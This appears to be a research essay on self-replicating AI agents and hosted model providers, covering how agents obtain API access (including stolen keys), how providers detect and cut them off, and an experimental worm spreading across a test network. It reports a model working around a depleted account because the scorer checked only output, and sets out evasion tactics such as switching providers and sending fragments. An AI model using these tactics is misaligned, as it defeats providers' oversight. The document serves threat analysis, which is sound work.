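The agent needs to understand less if it receives an action to run rather than advice to interpret. In the experiments by Hemadri and colleagues, the larger model supplied the next action whenever it took over a step. In the household game, this brought the pair's score within half a percentage point of the larger model's. The choir's agent would also do better with an exact command than with a paragraph about disk space, provided the command was right for that machine.

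### Keeping track over days

The agent frees disk space and the site comes back, but the log keeps growing and fills the disk again three weeks later. If the agent kept no note of the cause, it has to start the diagnosis over. The hosted model may even have recommended measuring the log's growth and then setting a size limit the next day, but the agent never followed up.

The weak agent has to keep its memory in its own files from one day to the next. With Anthropic's API, the customer's software has to resend the earlier conversation with each request, and the advice feature stores nothing on the server after its response. Something also has to decide what goes into the agent's files and when to read them. This may be part of why small models struggled to join the steps of replication in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

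The experiments in the table are weak evidence on this ability, because all of them use tasks with a clear end. A harness could do part of the job by sending the agent's notes to the hosted model every morning and asking what needs attention. That might work well for the choir, but the hosted model would then join the steps together, and the agent would need it every day.

### When the small model is only a relay

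The agent can remedy most of these weaknesses by sending more of the work to the hosted model. It can query the hosted model at every step, forward the full record and run whatever command comes back. In the extreme case, the small model only passes messages between the machine and the hosted model, so its own ability hardly matters.

Passing messages doesn't require much intelligence, and strong models are sometimes worse at it. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models on questions that require facts from several articles. One model planned the work and the other solved the problem with search tools. Accuracy was 32% with Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, and 74% with the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver. As planner, Opus often answered from memory, so the solver never searched. GPT-5 had a similar weakness in the NVIDIA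 experiment. Its exam score fell from 35% to 21% when it could call other models, because it kept choosing the weaker GPT-5-mini.

These results support the argument about calls, since a weak model that reliably delegates can do better than a strong one that doesn't. But an agent that delegates everything is an API-only replicator. It depends entirely on API access, and a short ordinary program could do the work of its small model.

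The figures in the table give a rough idea of what that dependence costs. Suppose access either works for a whole task or fails for all of it, and a mixed agent without access does the task alone. Let S, L and P be the success rates of the small model, the large model and the pair, and let a be the share of tasks for which access works. A relay succeeds at a × L of its tasks. A mixed agent succeeds at a × P + (1 − a) × S. The relay does better only when

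a > S / (L − P + S).

This threshold is 56% for the software tasks and 94% for the command-line tasks of Hemadri and colleagues, where the small models did much better. If access worked half of the time, a relay would complete 31% of the software tasks and a mixed agent 33%, so the small model would hardly be worth carrying. On the command-line tasks, the relay would complete 49% and the mixed agent 87%. After a permanent cut-off, the relay would complete nothing, while the mixed agent would still complete 18% of the software tasks or 81% of the command-line tasks. The estimate is for short tasks, not replication, but the same trade-off should apply.

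Greater ability also reduces the number of calls while access lasts. Training the NVIDIA model to delegate cut its calls to GPT-5 from 6.0 to 1.6 per task and raised its scores. Its average cost over the exam and a second set of questions fell from 27.6 to 9.2 cents. Hemadri and colleagues gave one of their small models extra training to act more consistently when tools failed or information was missing. The share of command-line steps it delegated fell from 36% to 16%, while its success rate rose from 94% to 96%. Such an agent spends less and gives the provider fewer requests to examine.

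### What advice cannot supply

Some problems remain even when the agent knows exactly what to do. Suppose the hosting company has suspended the server for the choir's site over an unpaid bill. A strong model can read the notice and explain how to restore the service, but the agent still needs the money. If the company also asks for the account holder's identity document, the agent needs a valid identity that the company will accept, which the strong model can't provide by explaining the form.

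An agent also needs a working machine and a network connection before it can call a stronger model. If a new copy fails to start, it can't ask that model why, although the agent that made it might be able to. In Palisade's test with Qwen3.5-122B, half of the helpers never started.

Good advice can help the agent compare server prices or find paid work. But a hosting company still has to rent it a machine, a customer has to pay it, and a provider has to give it an account.

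## Getting and keeping access: keys, payment and identity checks

An agent can't call a hosted model without an API key, a string of characters that its software sends with each request. The provider uses the key to identify the account to charge. Somebody must have opened that account and attached a card or a credit balance to it, and some providers also ask for proof that a real person or company is responsible for it.

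An API key works for whoever holds it, so an agent can use one without opening the account or passing an identity check itself, as long as somebody did. It can inherit a key from its owner, buy access with its own money, go through a reseller or use a stolen key. Keeping access is harder than getting it, because a replicating agent needs access for as long as it runs, and so does every copy.

### Access inherited from an owner

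Most agents start with access because a person set them up. When Alice's BobClaw copies itself to a new server, it can copy her API key along with its text files, and the new agent's calls go on her bill. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that the owner may also have given the agent a card number or left its browser logged in to a payment service. Alice has already passed any checks the provider required. The new agent keeps its access until she notices the bill or the money runs out.

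Agents inside AI companies inherit much more access. Wiblin (2026) describes a METR report on what unreleased models could get away with at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR concluded that agents at all four companies could start small unapproved deployments, partly because agents usually have the same permissions as the employee who runs them. At Anthropic, METR's embedded researcher found a gap large enough to run about one copy of a leading model. He expected that if an agent used the gap for anything substantial, the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

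The report also describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to solve a task with the help of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It had been given login details for an account, but the account had no credit left. Opus reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, not how it had completed the task. It searched online, found somebody offering a free model and used that instead.

So an agent can replace a lost account in the middle of a task, without money or a new identity. But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by 2026 almost any free model could replace it. A free model is less likely to be good enough for the hard steps that a mixed replicator sends to a stronger model.

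In the *Persona self-replication experiment*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, the researchers supplied all the access themselves. They wanted to know whether a persona, meaning a character that a model plays, could move itself to a different model with a stronger model's help. They took a prompt for an "awakened" AI from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on example conversations) until it favoured this character. The fine-tuned model then directed its own copying:

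1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained what fine-tuning can do and asked the persona what a successor should preserve.
2. Sonnet turned the answers into a specification of topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid.
3. The two models produced 50 conversations that followed the specification.
4. The researchers used these conversations to fine-tune an ordinary GPT-4o.

To test whether the character persisted without the prompt, the researchers had each model rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, then subtracted the average rating of the other six from the rating of the awakened one. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the original persona's model +0.88 and the copy +1.38. Training on the same conversations had much less effect on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, whose score rose from +0.25 to +0.42.

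In a second test, the original saw two answers and had to pick its own. Against the copy, it picked correctly 58% of the time when both models had the persona's prompt, which is close to guessing, and 98% of the time when the copy didn't have the prompt. The original mistook the answers of an ordinary GPT-4o, with the prompt but no fine-tuning, for its own in 39 of 50 trials, more often than it mistook the copy's. The resemblance therefore seems to come mostly from the prompt's text, at least when the underlying model stays the same, and an API-only replicator copies that kind of text.

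The experiment is decent evidence that a weaker model can use a stronger one to copy a persona. But the persona never had to open an account or pay for anything, so the experiment did not test whether the weaker model could have gained access to the stronger one.

### Buying access

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source harness for agents that are meant to cover their own costs. A person starts the agent, names it and writes its first instructions. The agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to sign up for an API key, and pays for its server and model calls from the wallet. When the balance gets low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with money to spare can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself on that server. The copy then has to cover its own costs.

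Automaton agents run on Conway Cloud, which sells servers and model calls for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency. Its models have included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless reports that buyers need no account, identity check or human registration. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists OpenRouter and AI/ML API as other services that accept cryptocurrency for model calls, although services that accept cryptocurrency can still check customers' identities.

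To offer Claude and GPT-5.2, Conway presumably needs accounts with Anthropic and OpenAI, or with a company that resells their models, and those companies could close its accounts. If Conway lost access to Claude this way, every agent that bought Claude through Conway would lose it at the same time. Conway also offered Kimi K2.5, which it could keep offering without such an account because the model is open-weight and Conway could host it on its own machines.

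So an agent with money can buy access today without showing identification, but earning the money looks harder. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Fortune Cat reported having about $7.61 left after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. In *79 days, $2370 spent, $50 earned*, another agent, samiopenlife, reported spending about $30 a day, mostly on model calls, so the $50 it earned covered less than two days. All five of its ways of making money stopped working within the first 40 days.

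The agents reported these figures themselves, and two agents are too few to generalize from. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a more successful one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, almost enough to cover $30 a day. In a more controlled test that Wiblin mentions, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Newer models may well do better, and *Personality Self-Replicators* reasonably points out that an agent can afford to work for much less than a person. Agents could also raise money through scams or donations.

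Breaking even isn't enough for a population to grow, because each copy needs money to start with. Suppose a copy earns r dollars a day, spends c dollars a day and needs F dollars to fund a new copy. If r is greater than c, it can afford a new copy every

F / (r − c) days.

An agent that earns $40 a day, spends $30 a day and gives each new copy $100 can fund one copy every ten days. Copying takes far less time than that, so earnings would probably limit the growth of a self-funding replicator long before copying speed did.

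COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* criticises Automaton severely, partly because an agent that stops when it runs out of money has a reason to break its own rules. But COAI Research thinks current versions probably can't do serious harm.

### Resold and stolen access

The largest reported case of improper access involved companies rather than agents. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

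This is strong evidence that the checks in place at the time did not keep out a well-funded organisation. A replicating agent wouldn't need to match that effort, because it could buy access from the same reseller, which already mixed the developers' traffic with requests from unrelated buyers. The agent would still have to pay, and it would depend on a business that Anthropic was trying to shut down.

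The networks were also not fully anonymous, despite their many accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active. Anthropic has since tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts.

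A stolen key lets its user avoid both payment and identity checks. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 an attacker stole one of its API keys from a researcher's personal cloud server, which a software fault had left open to the internet. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. METR suspects that the attacker was looking for exposed keys in general. In May a second group probed METR's systems, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to leading models, but got nothing.

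METR was an unusually easy target. The developer had given it free credits, so it received no bill, and the key couldn't have a spending limit. Its staff were also used to very heavy usage and strange error messages. At the theft's average rate of about $28,600 a day, a key with a $500 limit would have hit that limit in 25 minutes. The case shows that a stolen key can last for weeks, but it is weak evidence of how long a typical one lasts.

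The stolen key also worked only for public models. METR has stricter protection for keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards, and it found no sign that the attacker reached them.

### Who has to show identification

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites RepliBench's 2025 finding that models struggled with identity verification in particular. Models have since improved a great deal, and providers have added checks.

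OpenAI requires organisations that use its API to verify themselves with a physical identity document, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, a rule aimed at people who stockpile and resell accounts. The selfie checks that some ChatGPT users met in June 2026 instead let adults correct OpenAI's age-prediction system when it has mistaken them for minors.

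Anthropic's checks are narrower. Under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, it can ask for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. A spokesperson said this applies to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). That description doesn't support Huxiu's expectation that Anthropic would often ask for identification when agents carry out complex tasks, which would affect replicating agents much more. These rules are also changing quickly. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reported on 11 October that AI companies had introduced new identity checks that week.

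A person can pass an identity check on an agent's behalf. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that people might help an agent at any stage, because it pays or persuades them or because they like the idea of free-living AI. The provider then has someone to hold responsible, but the agent still gets access.

Some models aren't on general sale. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. An agent that could pay and pass an identity check still couldn't have bought Mythos 5. Such restrictions are a serious obstacle if the argument about API calls depends on access to the most capable model in existence, but most of the steps an agent gets stuck on probably don't need that model.

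The US government went further for 18 days and restricted access by nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users but kept its other models available.

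The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code, and that Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Commerce lifted the controls on both models a week later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, and that access returned on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

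A replicating agent that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access that Friday even if it had done nothing to attract attention. It could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening, so the loss would have mattered only if Opus 4.8 wasn't good enough. The episode also showed how little Anthropic knew about its customers at the time. A provider that can't tell what country a customer is from may also struggle to tell whether an account has a human customer behind it.

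### One account for many copies

Copies can share a key, so one account can serve many of them until it reaches a spending or usage limit. The key is a line in a text file, so an API-only replicator can very easily pass it to each new copy, though all the copies then draw on the same money.

At its release, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it writes (Cabili, 2026, *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Suppose a copy makes 100 calls a day, sending 20,000 tokens and getting 2,000 back each time. It would pay $20 a day for what it sends and $10 for the answers, before any discounts. The $30 total happens to match the daily cost samiopenlife reported. The table shows how long two budgets would last at this rate. The larger budget matches the value of the credits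 stolen from METR, and 13,000 copies is the upper limit from Palisade's simulator.

| Copies sharing the account | Cost per day | How long $1,000 lasts | How long $600,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 33 days | 55 years |
| 10 | $300 | 3.3 days | 5.5 years |
| 100 | $3,000 | 8 hours | 200 days |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | 48 minutes | 20 days |
| 13,000 | $390,000 | 4 minutes | 37 hours |

An ordinary owner's account could support a handful of copies for a while, but not an outbreak. A key like METR's could have supported about 950 copies for the three weeks that the theft went unnoticed. With cheaper models, the same money would support more copies. A more capable agent would also need less money, since a mixed replicator that handled nine-tenths of these calls with its own model would pay Anthropic only about $3 a day. The number of copies a given account could support would then depend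 on the agent's own ability.

Sharing an account also means that all the copies can lose access at once. Suppose a provider closes any given account with a probability of 10% each week. If 100 copies share one account, there is a 10% chance that all of them lose access that week, whereas if each has its own, about ten lose access and 90 keep it. The average loss is the same, but closing the shared account can end the whole population. An API-only replicator would have particular trouble recovering, because without a model no copy can work out how to get a new account. It would need a second provider already set up in its harness, or help from a person.

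The 10% figure is also too favorable to the shared account, which would attract more attention as its traffic grew. Every copy holds the same key, so anyone who finds one copy on a server can report the key to the provider and get the other copies disconnected.

Separate accounts spread the risk only if the provider can't connect them. The accounts in Anthropic's distillation case averaged about 670 exchanges each, roughly a week of calls for the agent in the example, and Anthropic still linked them. Separate accounts also need separate identities if the provider checks identity. Under OpenAI's rule, a person with one identity document would need more than 24 years to verify 100 organisations. A growing population of agents would therefore have to run more and more copies on its few accounts, unless it had many documents or many human helpers.

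## What providers can detect, refuse and shut off

An agent with a working key can send requests, but the provider doesn't have to answer them. The model may refuse, or a separate filter may block the request or the answer. The provider can also limit or close the account, or warn other companies about whoever is behind it. The argument about API calls holds only if none of this stops the agent.

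### Refusal by the model

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. Palisade's test, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gives a rough idea of how often models refuse to replicate. The paper leaves refusals out of its main success rates but gives the counts, and the last column here includes them.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copy, without refusals | Working copy, all runs |
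|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B did equally well when they complied, but refusals cut GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half. Refusals hardly affected Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test. OpenAI's models refused more often with each release (6%, 33%, then 56%), while the refusal rate of Anthropic's models went from 0% to 14% and then 10%.

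All of these rates were measured with the whole task stated openly in one prompt. An agent that only needs help starting a program on a rented server is making a request that ordinary customers make every day, so a model has little reason to refuse. The rates also vary so much with the setup that small differences between models mean little. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against one target, never against the next, and 78% of the time at the third link of the chain, although the job was much the same.

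A refusal also stops only one request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking user who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources and carried on. Anthropic removed the account after a tip from outside investigators.

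### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that scores text for a particular kind of harm. A provider can run one on each request, and on each answer before the customer receives it, so the provider can block an exchange even when the model would have complied. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Anthropic then investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

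Classifiers can also push users toward weaker models. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic blocks this kind of work on its stronger models. Zhipu (Z.ai), a Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills to train its own model. It gave up on Fable and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Such safeguards might lower a replicating agent's q, the chance that the stronger model succeeds, even if some model still answers the request.

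But a classifier only helps with the subjects it covers. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, and the biology classifier mostly allowed it, as Anthropic intended, because the same work can lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't be the only safeguard when the user's intent is impossible to tell. Most steps of replication, such as renting a server or repairing an installation, look far more ordinary than toxin design. Checks on single requests can also miss harm that is only visible in context. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware whose request to Gemini would probably not look malicious on its own.

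### Monitoring and limiting accounts

A provider can see more by looking at an account's activity over time and at similar accounts. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play some 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and none showed that the studio was deceiving its users for money. Anthropic says it often catches accounts like these through general signs of account abuse.

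According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators respond to a warning sign by reviewing the activity, trying to identify who is behind it, banning the accounts and using the findings to improve the classifiers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. It banned more accounts than this, since the study included only those with enough detail to assess.

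Replicating agents should at first be easier to group than most customers, because copies of an API-only replicator start with the same text files and their requests share a lot of wording. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in influence operations, whose operators reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. After identifying one copy, a provider could search for the rest, although this gets harder as the copies edit their files. The search also requires the provider to keep some record of requests, which some customers' contracts don't allow.

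Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make, or how much text it can process, in a given period, whether or not anyone suspects the account of misuse. The agent in the earlier cost example made 100 calls a day, so a daily limit of 1,000 calls would hold one account to ten copies. But it would also interrupt a developer whose coding agents make thousands of calls a day.

A rate limit on each account does little to constrain someone with enough accounts. At the peak of the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That traffic would be enough for almost 30,000 of the example agents, but it averages fewer than 860 exchanges a day per account. A replicating population that depends on one or two accounts would reach a rate limit much sooner.

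### Revoking keys and warning other providers

Malware that calls hosted models gives the closest real evidence of what happens when a provider cuts off access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, which requests new versions of its own code from Gemini to evade antivirus software. The malware also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. It contains a hard-coded Gemini key, so all copies of a given version would depend on the same key.

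Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTFLUX, presumably including its API key. Without the key, the malware could still have copied itself, because ordinary code does the copying, but it could no longer have used Gemini to change its appearance. PROMPTFLUX was still in testing and could not yet compromise a device, so Google never had to stop a real outbreak.

In June 2025, Google identified PROMPTSTEAL as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. Russian military hackers were using it against Ukraine. The malware gets its Windows commands from Qwen, an open-weight model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen API keys. Hugging Face could revoke the keys, but the hackers could run the same model elsewhere. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google was watching this reliance on an open model.

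Keys inside malware also help defenders find it. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different API keys (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, *LABScon25 Replay*). Most of the files were harmless and contained leaked keys (Paganini, 2025, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*), but some were malware that would lose access to its model if the provider revoked the key.

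Some malware carries several API keys as a backup. SentinelLABS found MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write ransomware on demand, partly by searching for files with more than one key, according to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. MalTerminal relied on an OpenAI interface that the company has since deprecated, so it would probably have stopped working eventually even if nobody had noticed it.

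These programs are a poor guide to what a capable agent would do when it loses access to a model. PROMPTFLUX can't look for another key when its fixed key fails, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 found a free model when its GPT-3.5 account had no credit. The programs also date from 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled its update of 16 November 2026 "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", so malware has probably become more independent since then.

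A provider can also cut off many users at once by closing the accounts of a service they share. Xanthorox, a toolkit for criminals, was advertised as running on its own privately hosted AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox. Every customer who relied on those accounts would have lost access to Gemini, even if Google knew nothing about them individually. The toolkit's other models may have kept working unless their providers acted too.

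Providers can warn each other about misuse. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating-app operation, which used those companies' models to suggest replies and create pictures. It also shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with the companies affected, but the platform's developer still had alternatives and later changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. Companies decide for themselves when to share such warnings, and a warning helps only if the recipient acts on it.

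### What each kind of replicator reveals

An API-only replicator has to keep sending the provider its instructions, notes and recent actions. The notes may include a plan to set up more copies or a list of servers where copies already run.

Even experienced hackers reveal information about their operations in what they send to hosted models. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the hackers' wider campaign. The hackers could have left those details out, but an API-only replicator has to send some of the information that matters to its plans, because the hosted model does its planning.

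A mixed replicator can plan with its own small model, so the provider may see only fragments of the task. A request to explain why a web server won't start looks the same whether it comes from the choir's agent or from an agent that is trying to install a copy of itself. But the less context the agent sends, the worse the help it is likely to get. In an invented example, a full record gets past the provider half of the time and then produces a usable result 90% of the time, while a fragment gets past 95% of the time but then produces a usable result only half of the time. The overall chances are 45% and 47.5%, so the agent gains almost nothing by revealing less. The handover and the provider's safeguards therefore have to be considered together. A more capable small model would help the agent with both, because it would need less advice and could ask narrower questions.

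Network defenders can spot a weight-based replicator more easily than an API-only one, because it transfers large files and does heavy processing. An API-only replicator mostly makes ordinary-looking connections to an AI company, so the provider may be the only organisation well placed to notice it.

### False alarms

Rogue agents can be hard to identify by their activity, because many legitimate agents also run all day, rent servers, install models and copy themselves. Alice's BobClaw did most of this at her request. Palisade's researchers note that transferring large models and starting servers to run them are routine jobs in machine learning. The user's purpose can be just as hard to judge. One group of hackers claimed to be in a security competition, and Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that their questions would have been harmless from a real competitor.

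Because replicators would be rare, even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose a provider serves a million agents, 100 of them replicators, and its detector catches 95% of replicators but wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate agents. It would flag 95 replicators and about 1,000 legitimate agents. If the provider closed every flagged account, fewer than one in ten closures would be correct.

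Instead of closing all the flagged accounts immediately, the provider could review them by hand, slow them down, or ask their owners to verify their identity, as Anthropic does for some suspicious accounts before banning those that fail. Each option gives legitimate customers a chance to keep their access but also gives replicators more time. Reviewing 1,095 accounts at 15 minutes each would take one person about seven working weeks, so a provider that relied on human review would need a team or a better detector.

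### How quickly a provider has to act

Anthropic doesn't give typical detection times, but some of its cases show how long misuse can last. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The key stolen from METR also lasted three weeks. These cases may not be typical, since Anthropic chose notable examples and anyone using a stolen key benefits from its owner's good record. The attacks were also directed by people, so replicating agents could be easier or harder to catch.

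Whether three weeks is fast enough depends on how quickly the agents multiply. As an illustration, take a population of API-only replicators that would double every five days if nobody interfered. Its growth rate is

ln 2 / 5 ≈ 0.139,

or about 14% a day with continuous compounding. The population shrinks if copies permanently lose access at a faster rate than that.

At this rate, each copy makes a new one about every 7.2 days on average, so the provider has to cut off the average copy within 7.2 days. The population doubles in five days because the new copies start copying too. The table starts with 100 copies, each with its own account, and assumes that a copy is equally likely to lose access on any day.

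| Average time before a copy loses access | Growth rate per day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +14% | 6,400 |
| 21 days | +9% | About 1,530 |
| 10 days | +4% | About 320 |
| 7.2 days | 0% | 100 |
| 5 days | −6% | About 16 |
| 3 days | −19% | Fewer than 1 |

Three weeks would be much too slow in this example. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure cited by Palisade, and even that delay would let the population triple in a month. If the agents took a month to double instead of five days, the provider could take up to 43 days on average and still keep the population from growing. Self-funding agents would have to earn money for each copy, so growth this slow is quite plausible.

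Copies that lose access also have to stay cut off. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days and was using new accounts under new identities within weeks. That operator was a person, and an agent might find it harder to return. If half of the copies that lost access regained it immediately, the provider in the example would have to cut off about 28% of copies a day instead of 14%.

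If all 100 copies shared one key and the provider took three weeks to notice, the population would grow to about 1,840 before the provider disconnected every copy at once. If the copies used separate accounts, the population would keep growing with the same average delay.

Providers can get some of the same benefit with separate accounts if they can link them. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together. It closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A population of replicating agents could survive in the same way if the provider missed even a small group of their accounts.

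### Switching provider and partial suppression

In early 2026, eggsyntax argued in replies to readers that the few companies whose models could keep a long-running agent going had a very powerful way to intervene. One reader objected that cutting off API access can't shut down an agent that is able to switch providers or fall back on a model of its own. Some of the human operators in Anthropic's report did switch between providers. Switching can still make the agent less capable, as it did when Zhipu gave up on Fable, and a weak agent may then fail at a step that needs the best model.

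Switching providers also gives the agent more time. Suppose each copy in the growth example can use three providers in turn. If the providers don't warn each other, each has to find the copy within 2.4 days on average to keep the total under 7.2 days. If the first provider to find it warns the other two and they act immediately, that provider has the full 7.2 days. Cooperation between providers could therefore matter as much as a large improvement in any one company's detection.

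eggsyntax agreed that stopping the agents would become much harder once a sufficiently varied population existed, but doubted that such a population would necessarily develop. Many evolutionary lineages die out. The outcome would depend on how well the agents could hide from providers and on whether a typical change to an agent's files made it better or worse at spreading. The case for a few companies holding the decisive controls has weakened since then, because more models can now run long tasks.

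Another reader compared the problem to antibiotic resistance. If providers remove only the agents that are easiest to find, the remaining ones will be those best at avoiding detection, and they can multiply to replace those removed. The reader concluded that a provider should use a measure only if it is reasonably sure of eliminating all the agents in that part of the market. eggsyntax accepted this reasoning for a population that is already evolving, but thought it would matter less, at least for a while, if there were only a handful of replicators and they rarely changed.

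The reader's rule seems too strict, because leaving the agents alone also lets them evolve. In the growth example, 100 copies become 6,400 in a month without interference, but only about 320 if the average copy lasts ten days. Each new copy could be a harder-to-find variant, so suppression reduces the number of variants even though it favours the evasive ones. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. The comparison is a better argument against banning agents one by one, since that gives the rest time to adapt. A provider that found one copy could trace the accounts linked to it and close them all on the same day, although the agents already found would keep running during the search.

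## Replacing the provider: open-weight models, better harnesses and retained help

Closing an agent's account stops the agent only if it needs the account. It might instead run a stronger open-weight model on machines it has broken into, or use better software to get more out of a small one. It might rent an open-weight model from whichever company checks its customers least, or keep using tools and notes that a stronger model wrote before the account closed. If any of these works well enough, access to a provider is no longer the barrier, and the agent's abilities without one matter again.

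### A stronger model on captured machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that never calls a company's API. It uses an open-weight model from 2025, without further training, that fits on a single data-centre GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. On a weaker machine it installs only its harness, which sends prompts to a machine that has the model.

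The weak machine still depends on a stronger model elsewhere, as it would if it called a hosted one, but no company can cut it off by closing an account. The owner of the GPU machine can switch that machine off, and the worm then redirects the requests to another GPU machine if it has one.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. They had planted at least one security weakness on each machine and did not tell the worm what the weaknesses were. In 15 seven-day runs without human help, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines on average and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers inspected the machines directly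 instead of relying on its logs.

The project had only 30 GPUs, so in the main runs every copy of the worm sent its questions to a shared pool of GPUs and never had to install the model. The researchers tested installation separately. In a smaller test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The network had five GPU machines. If failures were independent, a worm that tried once on each would almost certainly get the model running on at least one, but on a network with a single GPU machine, one try would have a 69% chance of success.

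At the start, the worm also relied on GPU machines outside the network, which stood in for earlier victims and ran its model until it had captured some of its own. A weak agent that starts on an office computer has no such machines. It must capture the first one by itself, unless the person who releases it provides a model or it can call a hosted one for a while.

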